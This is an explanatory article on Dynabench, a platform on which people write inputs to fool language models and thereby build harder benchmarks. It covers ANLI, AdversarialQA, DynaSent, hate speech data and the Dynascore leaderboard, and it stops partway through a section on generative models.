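# Dynabench: benchmarking AI with people who try to fool the model

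## Why fixed benchmarks were failing and what Dynabench proposed

Dynabench is an open-source web platform for testing AI models and collecting data for them. Users write short texts that a current model will get wrong but another person will get right. Those texts serve as harder tests and as training data for the next model. Facebook AI Research launched the platform in September 2020 with partners from several universities. In 2022 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, handed it to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its AI hardware benchmarks. The founders believed that the usual way of measuring progress in AI had stopped working, especially in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text.

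### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a shared task with test data and a metric, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. A model learns from training data, a large set of examples with the right answers attached. It is then tested on examples it did not see while learning, and its score is usually the share it gets right. Both sets normally come from one collection, so test examples look much like training examples. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* that a system tested this way can ignore a rare construction, such as negation, and lose very little. Most benchmarks were also static, meaning that their test data never changed after release.

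Much of the data comes from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, often through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Most have no training in linguistics. A researcher gives them brief instructions and a few examples, and they write sentences or choose labels.

Two of the tasks they supply matter most for Dynabench. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, a premise that describes a woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock entails that at least three people are on the dock, but leaves open whether she is supporting a family. In extractive question answering, a model reads a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. The best-known benchmark for this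 is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, whose passages come from Wikipedia.

### The case against static benchmarks

Models were passing human scores on benchmarks faster and faster. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), researchers took about 18 years to reach human performance on MNIST (handwritten digits), about six years to pass it on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and about one year on GLUE (nine language tasks averaged into one score).

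Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on GLUE shortly before models surpassed it. The average score had risen from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and paid crowdworkers averaged 87.1 on the same tasks. Models soon passed that mark, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, offered a harder successor. Models overtook people there too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Microsoft's model DeBERTa at the top of SuperGLUE with 90.3, against 89.8 for people. These human scores were a modest bar, though. Nangia and Bowman's annotators were non-experts who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples, and the two researchers called their own estimate conservative. A model could therefore pass 87.1 and still read much less well than a careful person.

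Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, the paper that describes the platform, put these histories on one chart. To make the benchmarks comparable they set the starting performance on each at −1 and human performance at 0. The formula is

normalised score = (score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

where the starting score is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If GLUE starts at 70.0 and people score 87.1, the models of May 2019 stand at (83.9 − 87.1) ÷ 17.1, or about −0.19: they had closed four fifths of the distance. The chart is good at showing pace. But a line's slope depends on both anchors, so a weak baseline or a low human estimate changes the picture without any change in the models.

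Douwe Kiela, Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh redrew the chart in 2023, in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, because the old one was by then "hopelessly outdated". They added the harder tests that researchers had built after SuperGLUE. The new curves were slightly less steep, partly because researchers now often tested models with few or no training examples for the task. The direction was the same. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene, was basically solved, and only BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, still showed a relatively large gap to people. The problem has outlived that chart too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, found that most benchmarks saturate too quickly for anyone to study long-run trends with them, and used a statistical model to stitch many together.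 (Saturation now usually means that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. The Dynabench team mostly meant that models had matched the human score.)

*Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022) gives two possible explanations for fast progress on benchmarks, either "we are done" or "we have a measurement problem". The evidence for a measurement problem came from challenge sets, small collections of test items that researchers design to probe one suspected weakness in a model.

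McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set for NLI called HANS. They suspected that models relied on shortcuts, such as answering "entailed" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. That shortcut usually works on ordinary test data, but it fails on a pair like "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge", which share every word but describe different events. HANS contains many examples on which such shortcuts fail, and models that scored well on the standard test did very badly on it, including Google's BERT, then among the best. Kiela and colleagues, in their survey of such failures, noted that adding one sentence to a passage could also make a question-answering model answer wrongly. They also admitted that challenge sets could not replace benchmarks, since results on them can be unstable and many are too small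 to support firm comparisons.

Models could score well while understanding little, partly because of how crowdworkers had written the data. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It could not do the task without the premises, but it scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

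The workers' writing habits left clues to the labels. When they needed a false sentence, they often negated something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" were signs of a contradiction. For example, one worker wrote that the bamboo seller was not taking money for her sticks. For a possibly true sentence they tended to add a purpose, and for a true one they made the caption vaguer. Some of these habits came from the instructions. The sample premise had two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence, and "outdoors" and "animal" were both among the five words most typical of entailment. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact, an accident of the dataset that lets a model guess the label without doing the task.

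Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test data into items their classifier had guessed correctly and items it had missed. The strongest of the three full NLI models they tried scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the guessable items and 72.7% on the others. Artifacts explain a large part of the high scores but not all of them, because 72.7% is far above chance and the items the classifier missed may be harder for other reasons.

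The data was also hard to clean afterwards. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word survives mainly in the other two classes and becomes a new clue. Having a language model write the examples does not help much either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI and 88% on items that GPT-4 had written. Gururangan and colleagues suggested using a baseline or adversarial system to flag examples that rely on overused patterns. Other researchers had already tried having people work against a model directly.

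### Earlier contests between people and models

In 2011, *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, described a game for finding "unknown unknowns", cases where a model is confident and wrong. Workers on Mechanical Turk submitted addresses of web pages that they expected a classifier to misjudge. One classifier detected hate speech and another detected adult content. Workers earned up to 50 cents for each error, with higher pay for errors the classifier had made more confidently. The first design worked poorly because workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the team showed them the model's classification immediately and had trusted judges confirm each error before payment. For hate speech, 27% of submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% when inspectors checked a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. Inspectors could have found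 errors at a higher rate by checking only pages the model was unsure about, but they would have missed the confident mistakes, which made up a quarter of the errors found through the game.

Ettinger and colleagues' 2017 contest, *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, brought in linguists and produced more exact evidence. "Builder" teams submitted systems, for example to judge whether a film review was positive. "Breaker" teams took a real sentence and changed one thing, turning "I love this movie!" into "I'm mad for this movie!" A breaker scored when the system got one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong, which points to the cause of the error (here, presumably, the word "mad"). But breakers saw only the systems' answers on a sample of data and had to guess how the systems would respond to new sentences.

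In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues showed question writers a model's top five guesses as they typed and highlighted the words behind those guesses. The writers were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which clues go from hard to easy and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. In one example, an author writing a question about Brahms mentions the archivist Karl Ferdinand Pohl by name, and the model answers correctly. When the author describes Pohl's post instead, the model's answer changes to Chopin.

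The project produced 1,213 questions, and the team checked that they were fair to people. Human players got 89.7% of a sample right, against 84.2% for ordinary questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. A leading system that had beaten expert players 475–200 lost to a comparable team 300–30 on the new questions. The attacks did not always carry over between models. Questions written to fool a text-search system also made neural networks less accurate, but questions written to fool a neural network had little effect on the search system.

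Unlike these projects, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) retrained the model and sent people back to attack the new version. The model was a classifier of offensive messages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers trained a new classifier on the results and repeated the cycle for three rounds of 1,000 messages. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages written without a model to fool. The scores below are F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed offences and false alarms.

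| Test data | Original classifier | After 3 rounds of ordinary data | After 3 rounds of adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial messages because workers had to fool it every time. Adversarial training raised scores by about 26 points on adversarial messages but lowered them by about four on each of the other tests. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with about 1% by the third adversarial round, where workers relied more on negation. The adversarial messages also relied more on figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

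Adversarial filtering was a cheaper way to get hard items, because a program selected them. For *SWAG* (2018), a test of common sense, a language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each item, and a filter kept the nine that a second program was least able to tell from real ones. People only checked what was left. BERT solved SWAG within months, and *HellaSwag* (2019) traced this to the language model that wrote the endings. Its style differed so much from human writing that BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, even when BERT itself was the filter. With endings from a better language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among sentences that a machine has produced, so it can't think of a new kind of clue as a Quizbowl author can.

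### The launch

Facebook AI Research opened Dynabench to the public on 24 September 2020. A later MLCommons announcement puts the launch in 2018, but Meta's own post carries the 2020 date. The platform was presented by Facebook researchers Kiela and Adina Williams, who are listed first and last on the 2021 paper. Researchers from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, University College London and Stanford joined as "owners" of individual tasks. Dynabench started with four tasks, all in English: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

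Meta AI credited the earlier contests and Adversarial NLI, a dataset that Facebook researchers had recently collected the same way. It presented Dynabench's scale as new, with many tasks on a single platform. Each task would run in rounds. People would attack the best available model until a stronger one could handle most of the old attacks and replace it. The post compared a static benchmark to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions. It even claimed that the process "cannot saturate", though that holds only while people can still find mistakes at a cost someone can afford.

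In their 2021 paper, Kiela and colleagues state a "guiding hypothesis" that the field will progress faster if researchers use both people and live models to collect data and test models. They propose measuring a model's quality by how often it errs when people are trying to make it err.

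## How adversarial examples were collected, task by task

The data for Dynabench's first NLI rounds were collected before the platform existed. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gathered three rounds of examples from Mechanical Turk workers and named the dataset ANLI. The other launch tasks adapted the same procedure.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

Each round started with a target model that people would try to fool. In the first round, this was a large version of BERT that the researchers had trained on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. A worker, the "writer", saw a short Wikipedia passage, which served as the premise, and a label to aim for. The writer had to produce a statement that was "definitely correct" given the passage, "definitely incorrect", or neither. The instructions used this wording instead of the labels' technical names.

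The writer typed a hypothesis and immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model picked the label the writer meant the hypothesis to have, the writer tried again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model picked another label, the writer explained why it might have gone wrong, and the task ended. Writers earned a bonus for each error that other people confirmed.

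Two other workers labelled each example that had fooled the model, because the writer could be wrong. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a real model error. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie. These workers could also overrule the writer by agreeing on a different label. The team threw out examples that produced no agreement.

One second-round passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer needed a contradiction and wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model chose entailment. The first and third verifiers agreed with the writer. The second reasonably thought the passage didn't settle the question, since it never quite rules out that a melee weapon could work at a distance. Almost every important word of the hypothesis is also in the passage,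 so the model may have taken the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposes.

After each round, the team built new training and test sets. The test set contained only confirmed model errors, with the three labels in equal numbers. It included examples by writers whose work was never used for training, so a model could not gain much by learning individual writers' habits. The training set also included examples the model had labelled correctly. The team then trained a stronger model on the old and new data, which writers tried to fool in the next round.

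From the second round on, the targets were copies of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The copies differed only in their random starting points, and the system picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. ANLI has 162,865 examples for training, 3,200 for tuning models, and 3,200 for testing.

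### Counting the errors

The main measure of a round is the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = model errors confirmed by other people ÷ all examples collected

| ANLI round | Target model | Passages | Validated model error rate | Mean tries per confirmed error | Mean time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa copies | Wikipedia | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
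| 3 | RoBERTa copies | Mixed | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of examples, and verifiers confirmed about three fifths of those disagreements as model errors. In the later rounds, they confirmed only about half. As the models improved, a larger share of the apparent errors were disputes about the right answer.

Nie and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign of a better model, as long as the annotators and passages stay comparable. The rate rose slightly in the third round because the passages changed; on Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92%. The limit on tries also doubled after the first round, which could have lowered the rate even without a better model, because failed attempts count among the examples collected.

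The first target model scored 91.3% on SNLI but 0.0% on the first round's test set, because that set contained only examples that had already fooled it, as was the case for Dinan and colleagues' original classifier. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6% on the same test. In later rounds a writer had to fool only the copy of the model that the system happened to pick, so other copies could still answer correctly. Even so, the target models scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, below the 33% that guessing would give, evidently because the writers had found weaknesses that the copies shared.

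After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets. But a version that saw only the hypotheses reached 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two, so RoBERTa gained very little from the premises there. Nie and colleagues did not think bad training data was the cause, because RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored about 86% on MNLI, as high as BERT trained on the much larger SNLI and MNLI combined. They concluded that the test sets were too hard for the models of the time.

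The 2021 Dynabench paper lists an error rate of 33.24% for NLI over 170,294 examples, whereas the ANLI paper gives 9.52% for its three rounds together. ANLI's datasets add up to 169,265 examples, so only about 1,000 were new. Even if all of those had been confirmed errors, the overall rate would have risen only to about 10%. The two rates must therefore have been counted differently, and the gap between them is not evidence that models got worse or that annotators got better.

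### The web version and its workers

Anyone with a browser could try to fool a model on Dynabench. The platform ran the target models on its own servers with TorchServe, a program for putting trained models online, and showed users the model's probabilities within moments. An "inspect model" button used a method called integrated gradients to show how much each word had contributed to the prediction. The method moves step by step from a blank input to the real text and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each word along the way. If the model labeled a film review positive, the user could see which words had contributed most to that label and try changing them.

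Users could also explain why their label was right and why the model had failed or, if it answered correctly, why it might have failed. For a fourth NLI round, Kiela and colleagues collected the explanation of the label separately from the explanation of the model's failure. They also targeted two models with different architectures so that the data would depend less on one model's weaknesses.

Paid crowdworkers supplied examples as well as volunteers. A tool called Mephisto connected them to the same system from marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists. Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*. Krista Pawloski, who had worked there since 2008 and helped to organise its workers, confirmed the closure two weeks later in *What the End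 of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times. Pawloski wrote that Amazon had been pulling back for years while competitors such as Prolific and Appen took over more of the market. Researchers who want to repeat the Dynabench rounds will have to recruit through those companies or similar ones.

### Question answering

In extractive question answering, two people can mark slightly different stretches of text and both be right, so deciding whether a model has been fooled requires a rule. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked workers to write a question about a Wikipedia passage and highlight the answer. The model then marked its own answer, and a program scored their word overlap, again using F1. The worker won, by fooling the model, only if the score was 40% or less. If the worker marked "New York" and the model marked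 "New York City", the score was 80% and the model won.

The team ran this contest separately against three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, which predates BERT, then BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The team kept 12,000 winning questions per model. The combined 36,000 questions are known as AdversarialQA, which became the first round of Dynabench's question-answering task.

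Workers reused less of the passage's wording when they faced stronger models. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged three in SQuAD and two in the questions RoBERTa got wrong. The questions also became harder for people. Other workers reached an F1 of 78.5 on the questions BiDAF got wrong and 73.7 on those RoBERTa got wrong, even after the team had removed test questions if none of three extra people could give the writer's answer.

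Bartolo and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind. The table shows the resulting F1 scores.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Score on ordinary SQuAD questions | Score on questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF helped almost as much as training on questions written to fool RoBERTa, and it hurt performance on ordinary questions less. This is encouraging for people who collect such data, because target models soon become outdated. The drop on ordinary questions also disappeared when the team added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of training on them alone.

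Some of the questions' difficulty was specific to the copy of the model they were written to fool. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same data with a different random start, the new copy gave exactly the right answer to 16.1% of the test questions that had fooled the original. For BERT the figure was 18.9%. They suggested targeting several models at once.

### Sentiment analysis

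*DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) tested whether sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, was as close to solved as it looked. It contains 121,634 sentences, each labelled by five workers and most taken from Yelp reviews. The team trained a RoBERTa model on existing review data and looked for sentences likely to fool it, such as ones from one-star reviews that it had labelled positive. For 47% of the sentences they gathered, most of the labellers chose a different label from the model's.

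The team trained a second model on these sentences and put it on Dynabench for workers to fool. Workers chose a label and wrote a sentence that other people would give that label but the model would not. Some started from a blank box, while others were given a real Yelp sentence as a prompt, which they could edit.

Prompts worked better than a blank box. Workers who had them wrote longer sentences with a more varied vocabulary, closer to real reviews. Without a prompt, many workers fell back on one trick, which was to mention what other people thought and contradict it (for example, "They said it would be great, but they were wrong"). A model could learn that pattern as easily as models had learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction in SNLI. The team dropped the blank box after a trial and kept its sentences out of the test data.

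Workers fooled the second model about 19% of the time. Potts and colleagues attribute this partly to a stronger model and partly to confusion about the task. Many workers also wrote sentences with mixed feelings, which validators labelled "mixed", an option the model did not have. The Dynabench paper lists a rate of 35.00% for sentiment over 19,975 examples, exactly the size of this round, so this rate also does not match its source.

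DynaSent's builders selected test sentences so that the target model would score 33.3, the same as guessing. ANLI's selection gave its first target model a score of zero. People scored about 90 on the DynaSent sentences collected through Dynabench. Training on the Yelp sentences raised the model's score on DynaSent's Yelp test set from 33.3 to 81.4, but its score on an older Yelp benchmark fell from 79.7 to 73.1. Potts and colleagues attribute much of this drop to different definitions of "neutral". Older datasets applied the label to three-star reviews, which often mix praise and complaint, while DynaSent used it for sentences that express no sentiment.

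### Hate speech

To collect hate speech examples for *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues hired 20 annotators instead of using crowdworkers. They trained the annotators over several months, paid them £16 an hour, and kept the group small partly to protect its members' welfare. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. An annotator entered a text, labelled it hateful or not, and fooled the model if it chose the other label. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputed cases.

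From the second of the four rounds onward, annotators made half of the entries by changing an existing entry as little as possible to turn hate into non-hate or the reverse. For example, they replaced the group under attack with "the local council". Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, a model trained on both versions has to learn which words change the label. Annotators also fell into habits, as the sentiment workers had. Some reused one insult with a new group's name each time, until the team banned such templates.

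The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Some of the early drop may come from the edits, because annotators made them without seeing the model's responses. But Vidgen and colleagues point out that annotators became more skilled with practice, which would hide some of the models' improvement. The rate over all four rounds was 36.6%. The Dynabench paper again has a higher figure, 43.90%, for the same number of entries.

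The team also tested its models on HateCheck, an outside set of 3,728 short entries covering 29 specific abilities, such as telling an attack from a sentence that quotes and condemns it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the last (Kiela and colleagues give 94%). The best model that HateCheck's creators had tested, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored 77%. The final model was about equally accurate on hateful and harmless entries, whereas an earlier one had scored 91% on hateful entries and only 67% on harmless ones.

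HateCheck was not fully independent of the training data, though. In the second round, the team gave annotators a list of known weak points to attack, and many HateCheck items test the same ones. 21 entries were identical to HateCheck items apart from capitals and punctuation. That is too few to explain the improvement, but training on examples that target the same kinds of weakness could explain some of it. Vidgen and colleagues also warn that a high score shows only that a model lacks the weaknesses HateCheck tests.

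### Machine help, images and emoji

Collecting these examples took a great deal of human work, and Max Bartolo, who had led *Beat the AI*, looked for ways to get more out of it. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo's team used AdversarialQA to train a language model to write similar questions. The system picked a possible answer in a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question for it, and then used question-answering models to filter out or relabel doubtful pairs. Given a passage about the actors who played a *Doctor Who* villain, a generator trained on ordinary SQuAD data produced a question about who had portrayed the character in a certain episode. One trained on AdversarialQA produced a question that requires comparing two parts of the passage: "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?"

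Adding the synthetic questions to the training data raised the best score on AdversarialQA by 3.7 F1 points. When crowdworkers then tried to fool the resulting model, they succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic questions. But the synthetic questions could not replace the human-written ones. In an early experiment on the questions that had fooled BERT, a model trained only on synthetic questions scored 21.2 points lower than one trained on human-written data.

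Bartolo and colleagues next gave annotators access to the generator. Their "generative annotation assistants" suggested questions that annotators could accept, edit or reject. Annotators finished over 30% faster and fooled the target model more than five times as often.

Other teams took the method beyond plain text. In 2021, Sheng and colleagues built AdVQA by showing people photographs and asking them to find questions that a leading image-and-text model would answer wrongly. Many other leading models also did badly on those questions. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk and colleagues addressed hate expressed through emoji, which detectors trained on words often missed. They wrote 3,930 short test statements to expose the problem, then had annotators produce 5,912 examples against live models. Models trained on those examples were much better at detecting hate with emoji and stayed good at detecting it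 in plain text.

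## How models were scored, and what the platform hosted under Meta and MLCommons

Each new Dynabench round added a test set on which older models had no scores. To compare a model from the first ANLI round with one from the third, someone had to find the old model and run it again. Facebook AI's post *Dynaboard* (24 May 2021) announced a solution in which researchers would upload their models and the platform would test them.

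### Uploading models instead of predictions

Most leaderboards collected a model's predictions on one test set or accepted scores that researchers reported themselves. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) objected in *Dynaboard* that such scores were hard to reproduce. Two runs of the same method could score differently just because of their random starting points, and researchers who had the test data could tune a model to it. Predictions also don't show how much time or memory a model needs.

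Once the platform had a model, it could test that model on any dataset or metric added later. Every test used the same copy, so researchers could not pick their best run for each dataset. Visitors could try any uploaded model, even if they could not afford the hardware to run it themselves. The best models could also become targets in the next round. A command-line tool called Dynalab packaged the models, and packaging a BERT sentiment model took only about ten lines of code.

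Dynaboard measured five things, including performance, throughput and memory. Performance was a score suited to the task, such as accuracy or F1. Throughput was the number of examples a model handled per second when given one at a time on an ordinary processor. Memory was the average number of gigabytes in use while the model ran. All models ran on the same virtual hardware.

To measure robustness, the platform used a toolkit called TextFlint to add typing errors and small rewordings to the test examples, then checked whether the model changed its answer. Calling a restaurant "baaaad" instead of "bad", for example, should not change the answer. To measure fairness, the platform made edits such as replacing "he" with "they" or "James" with "Jamal", and a model scored higher the less often its answer changed. Ma and colleagues worried that this score could give people a false sense of fairness,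 but they preferred an imperfect measure to none.

The 2021 Dynabench paper had proposed judging models by how often people could fool them, but Dynaboard instead ranked NLI models on the three ANLI test sets and on test data from SNLI and MNLI, which were ordinary static benchmarks. Ma and colleagues hoped to add the validated model error rate later.

### The Dynascore

Dynaboard combined the five measurements into one number, the Dynascore. Because the measurements had different units, such as gigabytes and examples per second, the team first converted them all into points of performance. They used the marginal rate of substitution, an economics term for the amount of one good that a person would give up for one more unit of another. If a user would give up 2 GB of free memory for one more point of accuracy, each gigabyte is worth half a point.

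The team had no data on what users would actually give up, so they estimated the rates from the models on the leaderboard. They sorted the models by performance and compared each one with the next one down:

exchange rate for a metric = average of (|difference in the metric| ÷ |difference in performance|)

They also turned memory used into memory saved, by subtracting it from a fixed maximum, so that more was better on every metric. Then:

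Dynascore = sum over all metrics of weight × (metric ÷ exchange rate)

Performance has an exchange rate of 1. By default it gets half the weight, and the other four metrics get an eighth each. With equal weights, a tiny, fast model that performs very badly could rank first.

On the sentiment leaderboard, DeBERTa scored 76.07 for performance and second-placed RoBERTa scored 73.74. RoBERTa used 0.66 GB less memory, so this pair suggests an exchange rate of 0.28 GB per point. Third-placed T5 scored only 0.54 points below RoBERTa but used 4.92 GB more memory, which gives 9.1 GB per point. T5 was worse on both measures, so there was no trade-off between the two, but the formula ignores the direction of the differences. The average over all six pairs is 2.42 GB per point, and the RoBERTa and T5 pair accounts for over 60% of it.

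Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. T5 is a large neural network, and FastText is an older and much simpler text classifier. The table converts their sentiment results into points, using exchange rates calculated from the published results of all seven models.

| Metric | Exchange rate | T5 | FastText | T5 in points | FastText in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1 | 73.20 | 53.32 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
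| Throughput (examples per second) | 1.27 | 7.12 | 32.54 | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| Memory saved (GB) | 2.42 | 22.94 | 30.31 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Fairness | 0.54 | 93.44 | 78.52 | 174.6 | 146.7 |
| Robustness | 1.09 | 77.99 | 65.82 | 71.8 | 60.6 |

(The paper gives 16 GB as the maximum for memory, but its published scores only work out with 32 GB, so the table uses that. The choice adds the same amount to every model.)

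Under the default weights, T5 scores 69.3 and FastText 57.3. An engineer who has to fit a model onto a small device might instead divide the weight equally between performance, throughput and memory. FastText would then lead by 30.5 to 29.4. Ma and colleagues show the same reversal in a screenshot of the leaderboard.

The default weights are less even-handed in effect than they look. On this leaderboard, a model can make up for one lost point of performance by gaining about two points of fairness or by using about 10 GB less memory. A model can also get high fairness and robustness scores by ignoring its input. A baseline that gives every review the same label scores 100 on both, because no edit can change its answer. Its Dynascore of 57.94 is slightly higher than FastText's 57.39, although FastText is far better at the task.

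A model's Dynascore also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the question-answering leaderboard a year later, after new models were added. DeBERTa's score had risen from 45.92 to 46.49, though its own measurements had barely changed.

### Opening the platform to other tasks

Adding a task to Dynabench used to take months of programming. Dynatask, which Thrush and colleagues presented in April 2022, replaced most of that work with a short configuration file that a researcher could write in minutes.

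The file lists what people enter and what the model returns. For NLI, people enter a passage, a hypothesis and one of three labels, and the model returns a label with its probabilities. From this the software builds one web page for writing examples and another for checking them, and sets up hosting for models and datasets. The software removes the writer's label before passing an example to the model. The file can also set the rule for deciding whether the model was wrong, such as an exact match, a minimum word overlap or the worker's own judgement.

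A prospective "task owner" first submitted a short proposal, which an administrator had to approve. At that point, the team planned to accept every proposal that was not spam. Owners recruited and paid their own crowdworkers, and they could run models on servers they rented themselves, so that no single organisation had to pay for all the servers.

By then Dynabench had 24 tasks, some of them private, and had received 589 models and 559,229 examples. The example count probably includes the older ANLI examples, as the 2021 paper's count did.

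In 2021 the organisers of the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT21) used Dynabench for a competition that did not involve fooling a model. It was based on FLORES-101, a set of sentences translated into 101 languages. Those languages can be paired as source and target in more than 10,000 ways, too many for entrants to test and report by hand. Teams from Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent and Facebook took part, along with individual competitors. The competition raised the score on the full task by over 10 points of BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The organisers used only the model uploads, the scoring and the leaderboard, and collected no data through the platform.

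The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection, held at the NAACL language-technology conference in July 2022, returned to the original idea with a shared task on extractive question answering. In one track, teams wrote questions by hand to fool a model. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev et al., 2022) describes the winning entry. The team of linguists and computer scientists planned its questions around particular linguistic weaknesses and fooled the model 62% of the time. Crowdworkers had fooled RoBERTa 44% of the time in *Beat the AI*, but the model and the rules differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much linguistic training helps.

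### The move to MLCommons

Dynabench moved from Meta to MLCommons later in 2022. In April, the Dynatask paper still linked to Facebook's code, although Kiela and Tristan Thrush, the paper's lead author, had already left for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Kiela and colleagues' old code repository now directs visitors to MLCommons.

MLCommons wanted Dynabench to give companies and researchers standard measures to compete on in machine-learning software, as its MLPerf benchmarks had done in hardware. MLCommons reported over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. The Dynatask paper had counted 5,595 crowdworkers, about three times the number of registered users, so most of these paid workers had presumably never registered. They seem to have made up most of Dynabench's contributors.

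The new owner, MLCommons, also used Dynabench to run DataPerf, a set of challenges in which the model was often fixed and entrants improved the data instead. In an early image-labelling task, entrants uploaded a set of training examples, and the platform trained a model on them and scored the result. The first round had five challenges. In some, entrants selected training examples for speech or images, or looked for faulty ones. In another, which Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* announced in March 2023, entrants devised a strategy for "buying" training datasets with only limited information about what was in them.

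After that round, MLCommons merged DataPerf and Dynabench into one working group, Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR). Max Bartolo, who had led *Beat the AI*, became one of the group's three chairs. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2024) still listed Dynabench in *DMLR* among the infrastructure for "living datasets", which contributors keep adding to.

It is unclear whether the platform is active in late 2026. In July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, the group's page, listed a goal of three new Dynabench tasks a year and promised improvements for experiments with large language models. It also listed the goal of finding a "sustainable funding model", which suggests the group did not have one. There is no sign of a closure notice, but these goals are weak evidence that anyone is still collecting data.

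### Unsafe images and personal preferences

Two of the later projects on Dynabench dealt with generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing a label. Errors were harder to define for these models because there was no single right answer to compare with the model's output.

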